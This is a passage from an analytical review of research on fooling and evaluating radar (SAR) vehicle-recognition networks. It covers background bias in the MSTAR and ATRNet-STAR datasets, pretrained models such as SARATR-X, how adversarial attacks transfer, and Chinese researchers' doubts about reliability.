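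| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% |

In four of the eight networks, the clutter contributed more than the target did. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from their surroundings, the target lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct class.

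Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the target's mean brightness to the clutter's. Each vehicle type has a typical signal-to-clutter ratio that is similar in the training and test images. The team rescaled the clutter, giving each image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, so that the ratio no longer indicated the vehicle type. The clutter then contributed less to the classifications, but the larger networks still relied on it, probably because rescaling leaves the texture of the grass intact.

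*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) calls the background a "previously overlooked issue", although Schumacher had warned about it nearly two decades earlier. It proposes an extra training term to reduce the background's influence and reports better recognition on MSTAR. But most MSTAR test images show the same kind of ground as the training images, so this result does not show that the network would work in a new place.

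The background can distort attack results in either direction. A pixel attack on the whole chip can exploit a network's reliance on the surrounding grass, which nobody beside the vehicle could control, so results on MSTAR may overstate the danger. Reflectors on the vehicle leave most of the grass unchanged, so the network may still use the grass to identify the vehicle correctly, and the same reflectors might work better in a new field. *SRAW-Attack*, a paper from a Fudan team, calls this apparent resistance to attack "negative robustness" because it comes from the surroundings and not from the vehicle's own features. Researchers could test which effect is larger by repeating the scatterer attacks on vehicles pasted onto unfamiliar ground.

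### A larger data set from NUDT

ATRNet-STAR covers 40 civilian vehicle types in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. A Beijing company collected the images for NUDT with a drone, in two frequency bands and four polarisations, at depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each picture twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The data set is still several times larger than MSTAR.

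Liu and colleagues tested eight networks on ordinary brightness images, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The table shows the networks' accuracy with no attack applied.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Range over eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 76.4% to 96.4% |
| From X band to Ku band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 65.7% to 89.2% |
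| From 15 degrees depression to steeper angles | 43.1% | 39.9% | 30.4% to 43.1% |
| From a 60-degree sector to all other sides | 21.1% | 26.4% | 14.9% to 29.0% |
| From simple scenes to complex ones | 16.5% | 19.5% | 12.9% to 33.6% |

A change of location hurt recognition as much as many of the calculated attacks in the literature. Shaya ran masked versions of the scene test to see how much of the loss in performance came from the background.

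| Test | Whole chip | Background only | Square around vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| New scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The background helped the network in familiar scenes but misled it in new ones, where hiding the background raised accuracy by eight points. Accuracy was still only 30.8%, so most of the loss has another cause. Buildings and trees can block the radar beam or add their own echoes to the vehicle's. The mask also keeps a square 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's box is 45 pixels wide, so roughly two thirds of the "vehicle only" picture is still ground.

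The 63.3% figure for the background in familiar scenes probably overstates the link between vehicle type and terrain. The radar recorded each scene in four polarisations, and the official split assigns images to training and testing at random. Images of the same patch of ground can therefore appear in both sets, and a network might memorise the patch. Splitting the images by parking position would avoid this.

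ATRNet-STAR also has limits as a guide to military use. The drone flew at 120 to 400 metres, mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. The team used civilian vehicles and kept them apart. The results are a reason for caution about classifiers trained on a few simple scenes. A military developer with images from many places should do better.

### Pretrained radar models

*SARATR-X* (2024) presents NUDT's general-purpose radar model. The model learned from about 180,000 unlabelled SAR images through masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.

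Shaya found that such training taught a network more about grass and less about vehicles, the opposite of what might be expected. With the vehicle removed from the image, SARATR-X reached 79.2% accuracy on MSTAR, 5.9 points more than ConvNeXt, and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4.2 points more. The two models were about equally accurate on whole chips, so the usual accuracy figure would not show the difference. One possible reason is that most of a radar image is ground, so a model that learns to fill in missing parts becomes good at modelling ground. Shaya has not tested this explanation, and tested only one way of adapting the model.

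There appears to be no published test of SARATR-X against calculated perturbations. Its good results on clean images don't show that it would resist them, because A-ConvNet also recognises nearly every clean MSTAR image but fails under attack. SARATR-X's weights are public, so the test would be easy to run.

Researchers have begun to use ATRNet-STAR in attack studies. *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints*, listed by Beihang University in Beijing, describes an attack in which a generator sets the strength of the interference and a separate method picks the key points where it is placed. The researchers tested the attack on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, including its transfer between networks, and reported excellent deception. Using ATRNet-STAR extends the evidence to more vehicle types and a second radar. It would be more useful to calculate the attack in one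 scene and test it in another.

### Why a fielded system may be harder to fool

The best-supported reason to think published fooling rates are too high is that an outside attacker would know much less than the attackers in most experiments. Peng and colleagues write that when the owner tightly guards both the model and its data, research that relies on either is "insignificant or misleading" as a measure of real risk. In their own test with simulated images, the success rate of the best attacks fell by roughly half. The Adelaide simulations showed a similar drop when the attacker did not know the viewing angle.

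An attacker's ignorance of the radar's frequency may protect the radar's owner less. Networks trained on X-band images from the ATRNet-STAR dataset still recognised most vehicles in Ku band, so the vehicles must look fairly similar in both. A perturbation designed for one band might therefore work in the other, although accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. The drone's two radars also had the same bandwidth and nearly the same resolution, which would not be true of two unrelated military radars.

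Processing protects against some attacks more than others. In *SRAW-Attack*, the Fudan team compressed attacked images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, before a ResNet classified them. Compression reduced PGD's fooling rate from 79.1% to 46.2%, but reduced the one-step FGSM's only from 64.5% to 61.4%. The rate for the team's warping attack also fell only slightly, from 81.7% to 78.6%, presumably because bending an image smoothly adds little fine detail for compression to remove. None of these attacks was designed to withstand compression, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better. A reflector placed in the scene has a further advantage, because the radar processor focuses its echo like any other.

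Processing can also change what a network learns. Li and colleagues mention that the contrast enhancement in MSTAR's official conversion software makes A-ConvNet rely less on clutter. Two systems with the same network and radar could therefore have different weaknesses because of one step in the software.

Other sensors and human analysts should catch some errors, but no experiment described so far has measured how many. A photograph taken at the same time would show that a tank had been labelled as a truck, provided the sky was clear and somebody checked the label against the photograph. But if a system sorts thousands of image chips and forwards only those labelled as weapons, an analyst would never see a tank labelled as a civilian truck.

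### Why it may be easier to fool

Lemeire and colleagues argue plausibly that people read SAR images poorly, but they cite no measurements of how reliably trained analysts detect altered images. A study could measure this by showing experienced analysts a mix of clean chips, attacked chips and chips with randomly placed bright points, and counting how many of each they question.

The evidence about scarce training data is better. Liu and colleagues found that each halving of the training set lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The shortage of images of foreign vehicles, which Gao and colleagues also raise, therefore makes ordinary errors more likely. It is less clear whether the shortage also makes calculated attacks more successful, because the published experiments rarely vary the amount of training data while keeping the attack the same.

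Gaps in training data can reduce accuracy even when the dataset is large. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. They labelled 89.5% of the images as one of the other 30 types. Apparently the networks had learned to associate the 60-degree angle with those 30 types.

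An army with a new vehicle could benefit from this without calculating anything, if the enemy had never imaged the vehicle from above. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the published figures show only which labels the networks assigned, and the networks had no "unknown" option. A system with that option might reject some of the images. Shaya also suggests a simple safeguard. The operator always knows the radar's angle, so the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest stored image of each candidate vehicle and send the picture to an analyst if the gap is large.

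Changing conditions can undermine both a classifier and an attack on it. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. An operator could not rely on a classifier this sensitive, even without an attack. But the same changes alter a reflector's echo, so an arrangement calculated for one angle or place may not work in another. A commander might confuse such a system more effectively by parking vehicles under trees than by precisely aligning a set of corner reflectors. Nobody appears to have compared the two in one experiment, and a fair outdoor test of any calculated attack should include ordinary concealment as a control.

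### What Chinese researchers conclude about reliability

Researchers at NUDT question whether the technology is reliable. Li and colleagues write that it "remains to be explored" whether deep learning can recognise radar targets robustly. They think reducing the background bias would not resolve this, because the vehicle's own signature also changes with imaging conditions, and a dataset as small as MSTAR cannot represent that variety. Two years later, Liu and colleagues still describe accurate and robust recognition in an open world as unsolved, and say they have found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

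Gao and colleagues at the same university call the flaw in neural networks a very serious security risk for radar recognition, but they add that black-box attacks usually succeed less often and take too long to calculate for real-time use. Calculation time is less of a problem for trained generators such as the Hefei team's, which work almost instantly, but the objection about success rates still holds. The Fudan team also acknowledges that physically producing its warped images "remains challenging" and suggests deceptive jamming as a possible method.

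Su and colleagues present their attack research as a way to make recognition more robust, which implies that they do not consider current systems robust enough.

Chinese writing on military AI in general contains similar doubts. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He found that Chinese defence experts saw several technical obstacles to gaining the advantages they hoped for from AI, including problems with military data and with testing. The NUDT papers describe the same two problems in radar target recognition, where the standard data set is American and dates from the 1990s.

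These are all the views of published researchers, and a researcher asking for a better data set has a reason to stress the faults of the old one. The experimental results deserve more weight because other teams can check them with public data. None of the papers gives the accuracy of a radar recogniser in Chinese military service, so they cannot show whether the armed forces have privately solved the problems that universities describe as open.

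### Why the findings apply to other countries

The weaknesses are not specific to Chinese equipment. Most of the experiments use American images of mainly Soviet-designed vehicles, along with networks publicly released by American, Chinese and other researchers. ATRNet-STAR and the weights of SARATR-X are also public. Teams in the United States and Australia have run similar attacks and also obtained high fooling rates.

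The underlying cause is that a network learns to use whatever features separate the classes in its training images, whether the angle of a gun turret or the dampness of a field, and an attack changes those features. Schumacher and colleagues found that the methods of 2004, which predate deep networks, also used the background. The same thing happened with new images from a Chinese drone carrying a different radar.

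Some countries' systems may still be affected less than others. More varied training images, adversarial training and a rule for rejecting unfamiliar angles would all help, and a country with access to many foreign vehicles has an advantage. Sandia's identifier was trained on synthetic images, so it cannot have memorised the fields in MSTAR. But if a simulator drew the ground differently for different vehicles, an identifier trained on its images could still learn to recognise vehicles by the ground around them.
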